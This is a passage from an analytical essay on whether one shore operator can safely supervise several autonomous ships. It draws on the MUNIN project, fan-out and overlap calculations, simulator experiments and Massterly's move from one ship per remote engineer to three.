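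*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-day trial with four master mariners and one engineer, who each had about an hour to practise on the system. One operator missed an alarm while doing several things at once. In the collision scenario, the operator expected to solve the problem alone and called the captain late. The captain then had to make the final decision without having followed the events leading up to it. Badly chosen limits delayed some alarms, and one participant said the system "creates panic". Some of the software was unfinished, so a better prototype might have avoided some of these problems. Even so, the participants were under severe time pressure with only one ship in difficulty.

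The researchers added a third round in May 2015, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, to test how operators handled simultaneous events. Operators received multiple yellow or red alerts from one or two ships and had to decide which to deal with first, while radio calls and similar tasks distracted them. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the participants generally performed well and drew on their experience at sea to set reasonable priorities. But parallel events demanded more of their attention, and the researchers warned that more complex events might overload an operator.

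The report lists the hypothesis that one operator can monitor six ships "even if two events occur at the same time", and marks it "inconclusive due to limited data analysis" and "provisionally not declined". The summary at the front describes the result more favorably, stating that the tests were mostly successful and that the hypothesis of six ships "cannot be declined". But a test that is too easy can fail to refute a false hypothesis. The scenarios varied how many ships had alerts but not how many the operator was responsible for, so they cannot show whether six is safer than nine or more dangerous than three. No scenario had three ships in trouble at once.

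MacKinnon and colleagues rejected one hypothesis, that a system for predicting a ship's movements would let operators steer it safely and precisely from the situation room despite a delay of about two seconds. The operators had not had enough time to learn how the ship handled, and the system gave them too little help. The test involved only one ship, so its failure is not evidence against having one operator monitor six. It shows, however, that an operator who can monitor a ship may not be ready to steer it.

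A decade later, MUNIN's results can sound firmer than they were. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) credits the project with findings on operator workload and with "validated" interface designs, with the important qualification that this was within the project's own framework. MacKinnon and colleagues placed the control centre at level 3 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, which corresponds to a proof of concept.

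### Fan-out

Robotics researchers had already developed a general method for estimating how many machines one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time for which a person can leave it alone before its performance drops too far. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that word for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. If $NT$ is the neglect time and $IT$ the interaction time, meaning the attention a robot then needs, the usual formula is

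$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

The operator attends to a MUNIN ship for 10 minutes and then leaves it to sail alone for 50, so the fan-out is $50/10 + 1 = 6$. The fraction is the number of other ships the operator can visit while the first sails alone, and the 1 is the first ship.

The formula confirms MUNIN's arithmetic but doesn't validate the estimate, because neglect time should come from observing how long a ship can safely manage alone, and MUNIN's 50 minutes are just what remains of the hour after an inspection. If the operator made no inspections and only answered calls, MUNIN's other assumption, that a ship runs for 1,000 hours and then needs one hour of help, would give a fan-out of about 1,000, though nobody proposed giving one person that many ships. In a busy strait, where a ship might need ten minutes of attention after every ten minutes alone, the fan-out would be two.

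Even with good measurements, the formula gives only an upper limit. The drone paper *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes it as a bound for independent vehicles of the same kind, and points out that people who steer vehicles manually can handle fewer of them than people who supervise. The limit assumes that each machine needs attention just as the operator finishes with the last one, but real machines often have to wait, as the operator may be busy with another machine or may not have noticed that this one needs help.

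Cummings and colleagues extended the formula to include waiting. With their different kinds of waiting combined into one average, $WT$, it becomes

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If a ship waits five minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 6 to $50/15 + 1 = 4.3$, so the operator can manage four ships. With a wait of ten minutes, it falls to 3.5, or three ships. Each ship added to an operator's desk also makes the others wait longer. A centre would therefore have to measure waiting times with the number of ships per operator it intended to use, because times recorded with two ships would underestimate the wait with six.

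Exceeding the limit also has different consequences at sea. An extra ship keeps moving while it waits, possibly towards another vessel, whereas an extra robot in a search team may just stand idle until someone gives it a new task.

### Calls that coincide

Averages are a poor guide to this danger. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes research on the average demand for a person's attention from research on simultaneous demands, which cause bottlenecks. The fan-out formula concerns average demand.

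The formula in the previous section shows that the chance of overlapping calls depends heavily on the share of time each ship needs its operator. The figures below are again only illustrations and assume independent calls. The first row matches MUNIN's assumption if each unplanned call lasts an hour.

| Share of time each ship needs its operator | Time when two or more of three ships call | Time when two or more of six ships call |
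|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | less than a second a day | about 1 second a day |
| 5% | 0.7%, about 10 minutes a day | 3.3%, about 47 minutes a day |
| 10% | 2.8%, about 40 minutes a day | 11.4%, about 2 hours 45 minutes a day |

If MUNIN's assumption holds, calls from six independent ships would overlap for only about eight minutes a year, compared with 47 minutes a day if each ship needed help 5% of the time. The case for six ships therefore depends much more on how rarely the automation needs help than on how quickly the operator can inspect a ship.

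Ships supervised by the same operator may also be in the same storm, have the same software fault or use the same satellite network, so their requests for help are not always independent. One of MUNIN's scenarios was a storm in which the software for avoiding bad weather failed. The researchers simulated this on one ship, but if six ships in the same storm had the same fault, all six would need the operator's help.

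If each of six ships needs its operator 5% of the time, independently of the others, all six would call at once for a total of half a second a year. A single storm that made all six call for an hour would exceed this several thousand times over. If the ships always called together, the average workload would be the same, but the operator would face six calls at once for 72 minutes every day.

With two ships, the overlap in that extreme case would also be 72 minutes, instead of the 4 minutes expected if calls were independent. Giving each operator fewer ships would leave fewer ships waiting, but it would not make the shared problem less frequent. A relief operator with room for six ships could help if one desk were affected, but if the same fault reached all 30 ships in the group, five operators would need that person at once. Extra staff also cannot help ships that a network failure has cut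 off.

Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots' tasks are independent, which is reasonable for studying how a person divides attention between machines. An owner who applies the results to a fleet has to check separately what the ships have in common. The owner could reduce the risk of several ships needing attention at once by giving each operator ships on different routes or by updating the software on one ship at a time.

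### Slow events and fast ones

Simultaneous calls do more harm when the ships need answers quickly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each problem takes two minutes to understand and five to deal with. If six ships call together, the operator is ready to act on the last one after $5 \times 7 + 2 = 37$ minutes. That is soon enough to steer around a storm several hours away. But if every ship has an engine fault that needs action to start within 20 minutes, the operator reaches only three of them in time.

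Encounters with other vessels leave less time. MUNIN hypothesized that an operator could take direct control and avoid a vessel about 4 nautical miles away, and the tests did not refute this. Two ships approaching head-on, each travelling at 16 knots, cover that distance in seven and a half minutes. A free operator can use some of that time to understand the situation and turn, but an operator who must first finish a seven-minute task on another ship and then spend two minutes understanding this one will be too late.

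Six ships per operator is a plausible starting point for open water with little traffic, if the automation rarely needs help and most problems develop slowly. MUNIN's designers intended the number for those conditions and expected operators to supervise fewer ships as traffic increased. In slides from 2014, Porathe ruled out unmanned ships in the Singapore Strait "for a long time". In 2022, Porathe wrote that the number of ships per operator should change with the traffic, the weather, the condition of the ships and the operator's expertise and workload.

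Having fewer ships per operator would not necessarily make autonomous ships uneconomic. MUNIN's brochure estimates that an autonomous bulk carrier would be worth 7 million dollars more than a conventional one over 25 years, and attributes the gain particularly to changes in ship design. Moving from six ships per operator to three would add about 0.7 operators per ship to the payroll, and an owner could weigh their wages against that gain.

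The risk of boredom is another reason to give each operator several ships in quiet waters. An article in the shipping magazine Hansa (2021) suggests that, once the automation works well, boredom will probably be a greater risk than overload. On MUNIN's assumption, an operator who works 40 hours a week would get an unplanned call about every 25 weeks with one ship and about every four weeks with six. Calls would still be rare with six ships, but the operator would get more practice. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) still expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean crossings.

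When a call comes, a bored operator may know very little about the ship. The Hansa article describes a dispute about whether people should be able to take over in six seconds or six minutes, with engineers favouring the shorter time. Porathe's 2022 paper proposes a display to help operators take over faster. It shows the problem, the applicable rule, the software's planned action and the time left before it acts. In the paper's example, another vessel has failed to give way, and the operator has 36 seconds to intervene before the ship turns by itself. The software acts even if the operator is too busy to respond. But the display appears only when the software has recognised a problem, so an operator with six ships has to find any other problems during the ten-minute visits.

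## Simulator experiments on supervising one ship or several

Later researchers in Norway and the Netherlands compared people who supervised one simulated ship with people who supervised three or six, which MUNIN's tests had not done. Extra ships made the work harder in each experiment, but it is less clear how much danger they added.

### One ferry or three

The most thorough of these experiments comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which has an experimental control room, the Shore Control Lab. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise simulated vessels and intervene when something went wrong. The vessels were autonomous ferries, according to Veitch's dataset for the experiment (2023), which holds the raw performance and reaction-time data.

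Each participant dealt first with a handover from the software and then with a takeover, in which they had to notice the danger themselves. The researchers varied five conditions, each with two settings.

| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | video gamers or professional navigators | neither group did better overall |
| Passive watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
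| Number of vessels | one or three | worse performance with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | available or not | worse performance without it |

At NTNU, participants handled the two events one after the other and still did worse with three ferries. The overlap calculations for MUNIN's ships, by contrast, concern two ships that need their operator at the same moment. Extra ships therefore seem to worsen performance even when no two ships need help at once, probably because the operator has to find the ship in trouble and understand its surroundings before acting. In the AUTOSHIP test, $T_{MR} \leq T_{DL}$, each added ship can lengthen the response time, on top of any wait while the operator finishes with another ship.

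A takeover shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator looks at each of $n$ ships in turn for $d$ seconds. A danger that arises just after the operator has moved on stays out of sight for

$$(n-1)\,d.$$

An operator who checks three ships in turn for ten seconds each leaves every ship unwatched for 20 seconds at a time, which is as long as the shorter time limit in the experiment. If a danger arose just as the operator looked away from a ship, a 60-second limit would leave 40 seconds to understand it and act. An operator supervising one ship has no such gap, although their mind may still wander.

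Five conditions with two settings each can combine in $2^5 = 32$ ways, the same as the number of participants. If each combination occurs once, every comparison in the table is between 16 people and 16 others. This design is efficient because each participant contributes to all five comparisons, but the groups are still small. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of psychology. Chance may therefore have exaggerated the effects that the researchers detected, and they could easily have missed a moderate difference between gamers and navigators.

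The findings on skill also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill mattered in combination with the number of vessels and with decision support, in the gamers' favour. They also reported that the length of passive watching mattered in combination with time pressure. In the journal version, Veitch and colleagues stress that both groups had useful skills and neither excelled.

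Some caution about such combinations is sensible, because five conditions form ten pairs. Researchers who tested each pair at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent combined effect even if none were real. A combined effect of boredom and time pressure is at least plausible, since a bored operator who takes ten seconds to refocus loses half of a 20-second limit but only a sixth of a 60-second one.

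An owner would most like to know whether one person supervising three ferries with decision support performs as well as one person supervising a single ferry without it. With 32 participants, that comparison has only eight people in each group, too few for a reliable answer.

Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) also compared supervising one ship with supervising three in *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*. They came from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and from Kongsberg, which supplies technology for autonomous ships. In two simulation exercises with gamers and navigators, they found a higher workload with three ships. Some screen designs were particularly hard for the novices, and the design also affected how well navigators understood the situation. This weakens any argument that owners can recruit gamers as readily as officers, because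 an untrained person may do well with one display and badly with another.

### One, three or six

*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis from Leiden University, reports the only one of these experiments to include MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator. Arholm tested 13 men with navigation experience at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Each supervised one, three or six cargo ships off the Dutch coast and off Barcelona, in four sessions of up to 30 minutes. The first session was uneventful. The others included a vessel that broke the collision regulations, one that suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failure.

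| Ships | Participants | Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | Self-rated workload (lower is lighter) | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

Both ratings differed significantly between the three groups, and the number of ships accounted for about half of the variation in each. In the pairwise tests, only the difference between one ship and six was significant. Over 90% of the rise in the average ratings from one ship to six came between one and three. Groups of four and five people are too small to establish this pattern, but if it is real, much of the strain comes from having to divide attention at all, and a fourth ship might add less burden than the second and third did.

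The reaction times are even less certain. Participants with three ships reacted fastest on average, but the differences between groups were not significant. One lost recording left four people in each group for this measure. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between one ship and six runs from 34 seconds faster with six ships to 63 seconds slower, so the result is consistent with both no harm and a serious delay.

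Arholm also measured how close the ships came to the other vessel in each incident, and again found no significant difference between the groups. Participants who felt more aware of the situation believed they had performed better, but their ships did not keep a significantly greater distance. A flag-state Administration that asks operators how well they are coping would therefore learn how comfortable they feel, and would need to measure their performance separately.

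The incidents were difficult even for people supervising one ship. When a danger arose suddenly because the automation had failed, participants took 65 seconds on average to react, and most had a collision or grounding. When a red light signalled a technical fault, they took 55 seconds, because most did not notice the light in the corner of the left-hand monitor. Arholm had left out audible alarms and pop-up messages so that participants would not rely on them. A centre with proper alarms should do better.

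Arholm recommends designing future systems for one person to supervise several ships, provided the interface improves. Unlike the others, the four participants with a single ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. Asked how many ships one person could supervise safely, participants gave answers from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, given by only three people. Some participants thought they could handle more ships with a better interface.

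### How long it takes to take over

Veitch and colleagues set the time limits in their experiment, whereas other researchers have tried to find out how much time people need. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) carried out first experiments on highly automated inland vessels. According to the summary in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), the results suggest that a takeover can last more than 20 seconds even in a simplified scenario. Someone who needs that long would fail the stricter condition at NTNU even with only one ship to supervise.

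Takeover times are longer on merchant ships. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) used a survey about conventional ships. According to Christensen and colleagues, the answers suggest that people need minutes to reach the controls, regain their awareness of the situation and respond. The time available in a hazardous situation was also several minutes, but it varied widely. These survey estimates are weaker evidence than timed trials. A shore operator already at the desk would not have to walk to the controls, but would start without a view from the bridge window.

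If the time needed and the time available are both a few minutes, an operator with one ship may have little time to spare. Even a brief look at a second ship could use up that spare time if it came at the wrong moment.

The right time limit for a test also depends on the ship. At 16 knots, the speed of MUNIN's bulk carrier, a ship travels about 165 metres in 20 seconds, less than the usual length of a carrier that size. Large ships turn and stop slowly, so a warning 20 seconds before a collision would be useless however quickly the operator reacted. Limits of 20 and 60 seconds make more sense for small ferries in sheltered water. The NTNU experiment is therefore better evidence about harbour ferries than about ships on an ocean crossing, where the operator has more time but may be much less prepared.

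### Attention on a quiet watch

People are poor at watching for rare events. In an experiment that Arholm describes, Mackworth had people watch a clock whose hand occasionally skipped a second, and their performance fell sharply after about 30 minutes. Arholm kept each session to 30 minutes for this reason, and the longer watch at NTNU also lasted 30 minutes. Both experiments stopped at about the point where the decline is supposed to begin, so the minor effect of boredom at NTNU is weak evidence about how boredom would affect an operator in the third hour of a night watch.

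The problem already exists at sea. *Maritime malaise* (Linington, 2019) reports a warning from French maritime doctors that monotonous work may reduce seafarers' vigilance and increase the risk of accidents. Many seafarers have similar worries about automation. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes a study of open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. One complained that "crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". The answers reflect the fears of experienced people who work with these alarms, but do not measure how often those fears come true.

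More reliable software can make an operator less watchful. In a 1993 experiment that Arholm cites, people detected fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. Arholm also cites a small maritime experiment by Pazouki and colleagues (2018), in which all but one of the participants without specific training missed a failure that triggered no alarm.

Better automation can still be safer overall. In a hypothetical case, if an improvement cut failures from 100 to 10 while the share that operators missed rose from 20% to 60%, they would miss 6 failures instead of 20. An owner therefore has to measure both how often the software fails and how often people notice.

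Giving a bored operator two more ships addresses only part of the problem. The operator has more to look at, which may be why Arholm's participants with several ships seemed less bored. But watching three ships on empty sea may soon be as dull as watching one, and the operator now has to divide their waning attention among all three.

### Changing from one ship to another

The psychologist Mica Endsley divides situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, into perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. An operator who turns to a new ship can perceive the nearby vessels almost at once, as marks on a chart. It takes longer to understand that one of them should give way, and longer still to judge whether it will. An officer who has watched the same vessel for ten minutes has already done most of this.

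Arholm's participants often lost track of their ships when they switched between them. Everyone with more than one ship focused too much on one of them at some point, and ships that nobody was watching ran aground or collided. Twice, a participant with six ships took manual control of one to slow it down, turned to the others for a moment, and came back to find it aground. Both accidents happened in the session with no planned incident.

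Some participants took control of the wrong ship, which caused at least one grounding. When they selected a ship on the status display, the radar picture changed to that ship but the control window did not. Seven participants complained about this, nearly all of whom were supervising more than one ship. Arholm calls the problem "ship confusion". The MASS Code does not rule out the same mistake, but the remedy is simple. As one participant suggested, a single click should switch every screen to the same ship.

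Uncertainty about the software also took up participants' time. They knew that each ship was supposed to keep one nautical mile from other vessels, but could not see whether it had detected a particular vessel or what it would do next. When a ship met another vessel head-on, only two of the 13 participants waited long enough for the software to act, and the other 11 took manual control first. A cautious officer might do the same, but an operator who steps in whenever the software's next move is unclear is no longer supervising and has little time for the other five ships.

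### Loss of skill and of the feel of the ship

Officers on board feel the ship roll, hear the engine labour and notice that the wind has changed. Seafarers call this "ship sense". In the University of Southampton doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch expects remote operators to depend more on technology because they lack these physical cues. An operator on shore may see on a screen that the waves are four metres high and not realise how badly the ship is handling them. One officer in the Norwegian study did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of that height if it had not taken the bad-weather route.

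An operator who switches between ships also has to remember how each one handles, because a loaded bulk carrier and a small ferry respond very differently to the same command.

The simulator experiments may also have understated the value of experience at sea. A control room does not move with the ship, so the navigators at NTNU could not use their feel for it, which may be one reason gamers kept up with them. The comparison was fair for the task the participants were given, but it did not test the unusual situations in which experience might matter most.

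Porathe expects operators to lose skill when mature automation seldom needs them, and in a 2023 paper on alarms and handovers doubts that a remote operator who lost the skill of manoeuvring long ago could control a ship fully by hand. This is a problem for any plan that treats manual control as the last safeguard, because the software is most likely to hand over control in the hardest conditions, to someone who has not steered a ship for months.

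### Alarms that arrive together

Porathe describes a near-disaster on a crewed ship to show how alarms can mislead. Between five and nine on the morning of 23 March 2019, the four diesel generators of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the generators began to shut down automatically to prevent damage. The ship lost all propulsion at 13:58, with 1,373 people aboard. By Porathe's account, it came within ten minutes and one ship's length of running aground before the engineers restored power after about half an hour.

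Porathe, writing before the final accident report, thought that the oil level in all four generators was probably too low and that the oil sloshed about in the waves. If so, the eighteen brief alarms had one cause. An engineer who sees each alarm clear by itself and treats it as a separate event can easily miss the pattern.

The same pattern would be harder to see if the alarms came from different ships. An operator might get one brief oil alarm from each of four vessels in one morning and dismiss them, even if the same faulty maintenance procedure caused all four. Sorting alarms by ship, as the MASS Code recommends, helps an operator respond to the right vessel but may separate alarms that have the same cause. A centre with several similar ships needs a second view that sorts alarms by type of fault.

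### Porathe's proposals for alarms and handovers

For *Viking Sky*, Porathe would have preferred a design that let the crew delay the shutdown and accept the risk to the engines, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. On a control room's alarm screen, this would be a button labeled something like "Defer engine shutdown", beside the oil pressure and cylinder temperature. The engineers who designed the automatic shutdown had to weigh engine damage against safety without knowing where the ship would be, whereas a person at the controls could see that it was close to shore in a storm.

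Porathe's 2023 paper also develops the countdown display described earlier. The screen shows the weather, the light and the visibility, because some collision rules change in fog. An orange border means that the ship will handle the situation itself if nobody intervenes. If the software finds other solutions, the operator can choose one with a click. The operator can also correct the software's assumptions, for instance after another vessel announces its intended route by radio.

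This would help most with the delays that Arholm observed. The operator would not have to work out which ship had called, whether it had detected the other vessel, or what it was about to do. However, people may accept advice too readily. Arholm cites a flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants with an automated aid did worse than those without one when the aid was wrong, even though they had been warned in training not to trust it completely. Porathe concedes that the software cannot interpret every situation correctly. A centre should therefore also test its operators with wrong recommendations.

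Porathe's other main proposal is a set of "operator readiness levels". Each level specifies how quickly the operator can respond, and the software adjusts its behaviour accordingly. An officer already following an encounter may be ready within seconds, while one who has been busy with another vessel is more likely to need minutes. If the current level allows three minutes, the software has to call the operator at least three minutes before the deadline or solve the problem without help. Two ships approaching head-on at 16 knots each close 1.6 nautical miles in three minutes.

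The levels would also make the number of ships vary over a shift. Porathe suggests mixing harbour entrances and narrow passages with ocean crossings in each operator's day, so that the operator sometimes supervises one ship and sometimes several. This should reduce boredom and loss of skill. The centre would also have to know at every moment what each operator is doing, because a readiness level set in the morning would be wrong by the afternoon if the operator had become absorbed in a problem on another ship.

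Porathe argues that the automation should never hand control to an unprepared operator. The operator should still be able to take manual control as a last resort, but with simplified controls. An operator might set a heading and speed, drag a waypoint on the chart, or push a joystick in the direction the ship should move while software works the rudder and propellers. These controls demand less skill than conventional steering, although someone still has to choose a safe direction.

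Christensen and colleagues try another way to gain time. Their prototype uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to choose a cautious manoeuvre when the camera shows something unusual, such as a burning boat. The model can only choose a path that other software has identified as clear water or tell the vessel to hold its position, and the operator can override it immediately. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. A human may need 20 seconds to take over. The researchers also tested the whole sequence on the water, but with only one vessel, so they have not shown that the extra time lets one person supervise more ships.

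### How far the results carry over

Some features of these experiments probably made the operators perform better than they would at work. Participants knew they were being tested and could expect something to happen within half an hour, whereas on MUNIN's assumptions a real operator would wait weeks for an unplanned call. The simulated incidents also put nobody in danger, and it is hard to predict whether real danger would sharpen an operator's judgement or cause panic. Most of Arholm's participants also found the simulated traffic too light.

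Other features made the task harder for the operators. Arholm's participants had 20 minutes to practise on a first version of the system, which needed eight clicks to show how close another vessel would pass. Professionals with months of training on a mature system would make fewer mistakes. The results support the conclusion that supervising three ships is harder than supervising one under otherwise similar conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how much harder, because nobody has measured these opposing influences.

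Finding that more ships are harder to supervise also doesn't show that supervising them is unsafe. The researchers compared operators with more ships to operators with fewer, and did not include an officer on an ordinary bridge as a reference. An operator with three ferries might do worse than an operator with one and still do as well as a tired officer at four in the morning. Supporters of one-to-many supervision can reasonably ask for that comparison before a regulator rejects letting one operator supervise three ships. Opponents can reply that the owner should provide it, since the owner saves the wages.

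None of the three experiments tested two, four or five ships per operator, so researchers cannot tell whether performance declines steadily or drops at a particular number. Testing two ships matters because the step from one to two saves an owner the most staff. A better experiment would test the same people with every number of ships from one to six, over full watches, and would separately vary how many ships needed help. It would also include a colleague who could take over some of the ships, since a real centre would rarely leave one operator to cope alone.

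In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels "with acceptable performance in realistic conditions". The experiments described here are consistent with that judgement.

The statement does not mean that one person cannot supervise several ships, or that no company does so. Companies with working centres can observe real ships over whole shifts, which no simulator experiment has done. But they have less reason to publish their failures and, with a service to run, are unlikely to vary only the number of ships per operator.

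## The Massterly centre in Norway: from one ship to three

Massterly, a company that runs autonomous ships from the Norwegian town of Horten, raised the number of ships per shore operator from one to two and then to three between July 2025 and February 2026. Its ships carry commercial cargo, so they provide a more realistic test than a simulator. However, the operator supervises only the machinery, and the ships still have people on the bridge.

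### Three electric ships

Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen jointly own Massterly. Kongsberg Maritime's *Massterly opens Remote Operations Centre* presented the centre's 2024 opening as the move from testing to full operation, although all three of its ships still had crews.

The best known of them is the *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre container ship owned by the fertiliser producer Yara. It runs on batteries, holds 120 standard containers, and carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik in about an hour. Yara reported in 2024 that the ship could leave the quay, make the crossing and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched. The crew still moored it by hand. Kongsberg wrote in the same year that robot arms did the mooring, but Yara, which had little reason to understate what its ship could do, described the arms as still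 under test.

The other two, *Marit* and *Therese*, are battery-electric cargo ferries that carry groceries across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for the distributor ASKO. *ASKO's Electric Self-driving Vessels Christened* (MarineLink, 2022) reported that the ferries were equipped for completely unmanned voyages but would start with a limited crew.

Crews have shrunk on both routes. *Yara Birkeland* began with a crew of five and had three by 2024. Blair (2024), in *Kongsberg steps up autonomous shipping project with ‘chief-to-shore’ approval*, reports that the crew of an ASKO vessel fell from six to three in about a year and a half.

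### The job that moved ashore

The "chief" in the project's name, Chief-to-Shore, is the chief engineer. According to Kongsberg Maritime, one engineer at a desk in Horten can monitor and control the power management, ballast water and deck machinery of all three ships. The master and navigator were to stay on board throughout the tests and keep in contact with the centre by radio and camera.

The job advertisement *Autonomous Shipping* is for a "ROC technician" to oversee a group of vessels. The employer asks for experience as a chief, first or second engineer. The technician also maintains the ships, so part of the job takes place outside the control room.

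Engineering was the obvious place to start. Jarle Coll Blomhoff of the classification society DNV pointed out that automation already does much of the engineer's work on board, and that chief engineers are used to supervising it from a control room. Battery-electric ships probably make the job even easier, since they have no diesel engines to look after. Having one engineer supervise three such ships is therefore weak evidence that one engineer could supervise three diesel ships.

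An earlier Norwegian project, ROMAS (2017 to 2019), planned for one chief engineer on shore to look after three ferries. DNV's *The future of remotely operated machinery* explains that the pilot used only one ferry, the *Fannefjord*. The ferry kept its crew of five because safety rules for passenger ferries set that number, but a multi-skilled seafarer replaced the chief engineer on board and could take command of the machinery if necessary.

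*ROMAS* (Låg, 2019) lists 30 safeguards from the project's hazard analysis. Thirteen concerned design, two concerned training, and fifteen were procedures, including one for simultaneous problems on two ferries. But the tests mostly covered technical failures and functions, with little on procedures. Massterly's staff later found procedures to be one of the hardest parts of the work.

### From one ship to three

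In June 2024 DNV gave the concept an "approval in principle", a judgement before detailed testing that it could work. Kongsberg Maritime planned to have one person handle all three ships in tests that summer and expected full approval by the end of the year. Full approval took longer, and the approvals started with a single ship. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* gives the dates from November 2024 onwards.

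| Date | Step | Ships per shore engineer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | DNV's approval in principle | three planned |
| November 2024 | launch of the Chief-to-Shore project | none yet |
| July 2025 | approval for shore-based operation | one |
| October 2025 | extension of the approval | two |
| February 2026 | end of internal testing, start of a trial | three |

The centre had been monitoring all three ships since at least May 2024. The later steps changed who was responsible for the machinery, and therefore whether each ship needed its own engineer on board. On the first three-ship shift, the technician Kenneth Vestly looked after the machinery from Horten and kept in touch with the bridge teams.

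By June 2026, all three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, and one chief engineer on shore oversaw them all, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that works with Kongsberg Maritime. *Marit* still had two people aboard and was awaiting final approval to sail without them. The article does not mention whether the three-ship trial had ended in permanent approval.

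The saving is smaller than "one person for three ships" suggests. When each ship had three people on duty, the total was nine. With two on each ship, as planned, and one shared engineer on shore, the total would be seven, or 2.3 per ship. According to SINTEF, if several ships have trouble at once, a second crew on shore takes over responsibility for some of the work. If that required another engineer on standby, eight people would be on duty, one fewer than before. A larger centre could share the standby engineer among more ships.

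### What the authorities asked for

The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which is the Administration for Norwegian ships, decides when a crew may leave the ship. The Authority and DNV oversaw the Chief-to-Shore tests, and Kongsberg Maritime followed DNV's guidelines for remotely operated ships and for remote control of machinery. None of the accounts of the project gives the number of test hours, the faults the engineer dealt with, or the result that justified moving from one ship to two.

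The Authority didn't start with a fixed number of ships that one team could supervise. *Utviklingen innen autonome og ubemannede skip og rollen til kontrollrommet* (Bua, 2023), a presentation by one of its officials, describes an approach based on dispensations, which are exemptions from particular rules, and on moving functions from ship to shore. It contrasts one bridge team per ship with a control-room team that handles several ships, but doesn't specify how many.

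In *Autonomi på kurs*, SINTEF researcher Wennersberg (2025) presented preliminary findings on how Norway approves autonomous ships. Applicants face extensive documentation and vague test procedures, and the process makes little use of pilot test results. Wennersberg called for clear acceptance criteria and a closer link between tests and safety arguments. The findings cover Norwegian approvals in general, but vague tests would be a particular problem for a centre that adds ships. The centre cannot tell whether an engineer's response to a fault has become too slow with two ships unless someone has specified how fast it must be with one.

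The Authority has been willing to approve vessels with nobody aboard. In 2025 it let *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre survey vessel, sail without a support vessel. A project member quoted by Kongsberg called the approval "a hard-fought victory" that required extensive reporting and risk assessments.

### Why the engineer's ratio does not fit a navigator

The main difference is how much time there is to respond. Machinery faults often develop slowly enough for an engineer to deal with three in turn, but a navigator who has to avoid a collision on one ship may respond too late to a problem on another.

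These ships also spend much of their time near a quay, where a navigator has the most to do. Suppose that departure and docking each take ten minutes of an hour-long crossing, and that a navigator has to give the ship full attention during both. Each ship then needs the navigator for a third of the crossing. If three ships sail independently, two or more need the navigator at once for

$$1-\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^3-3\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2=\frac{7}{27},$$

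or about 26% of the time. A timetable could keep the dockings apart, but three ships that each need 20 minutes would fill the hour and leave no room for a late departure. An engineer also has work to do in port, such as adjusting ballast, but can usually pause it for a few minutes. A ship on its way to the quay keeps moving.

Wennersberg's slides include a scale that helps explain when one person can supervise several ships. Under "operator assisted" control, the automation can run the ship but needs continuous attention, and the operator can leave the controls only for short periods. Under "constrained autonomous" control, the automation is safely in charge and alerts the operator before anyone has to intervene. An operator needs constrained autonomous control to be free for other ships. The machinery on Massterly's ships seems close to that level, but in Yara's 2024 account a navigator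 on board was still watching the whole voyage.

Navigation also depends on what other people do, and Kongsberg describes the waters around *Yara Birkeland*'s route as busy. Nobody can measure whether the person steering a motorboat has seen the ship, whereas sensors can measure a battery's temperature directly.

### Ship and shore

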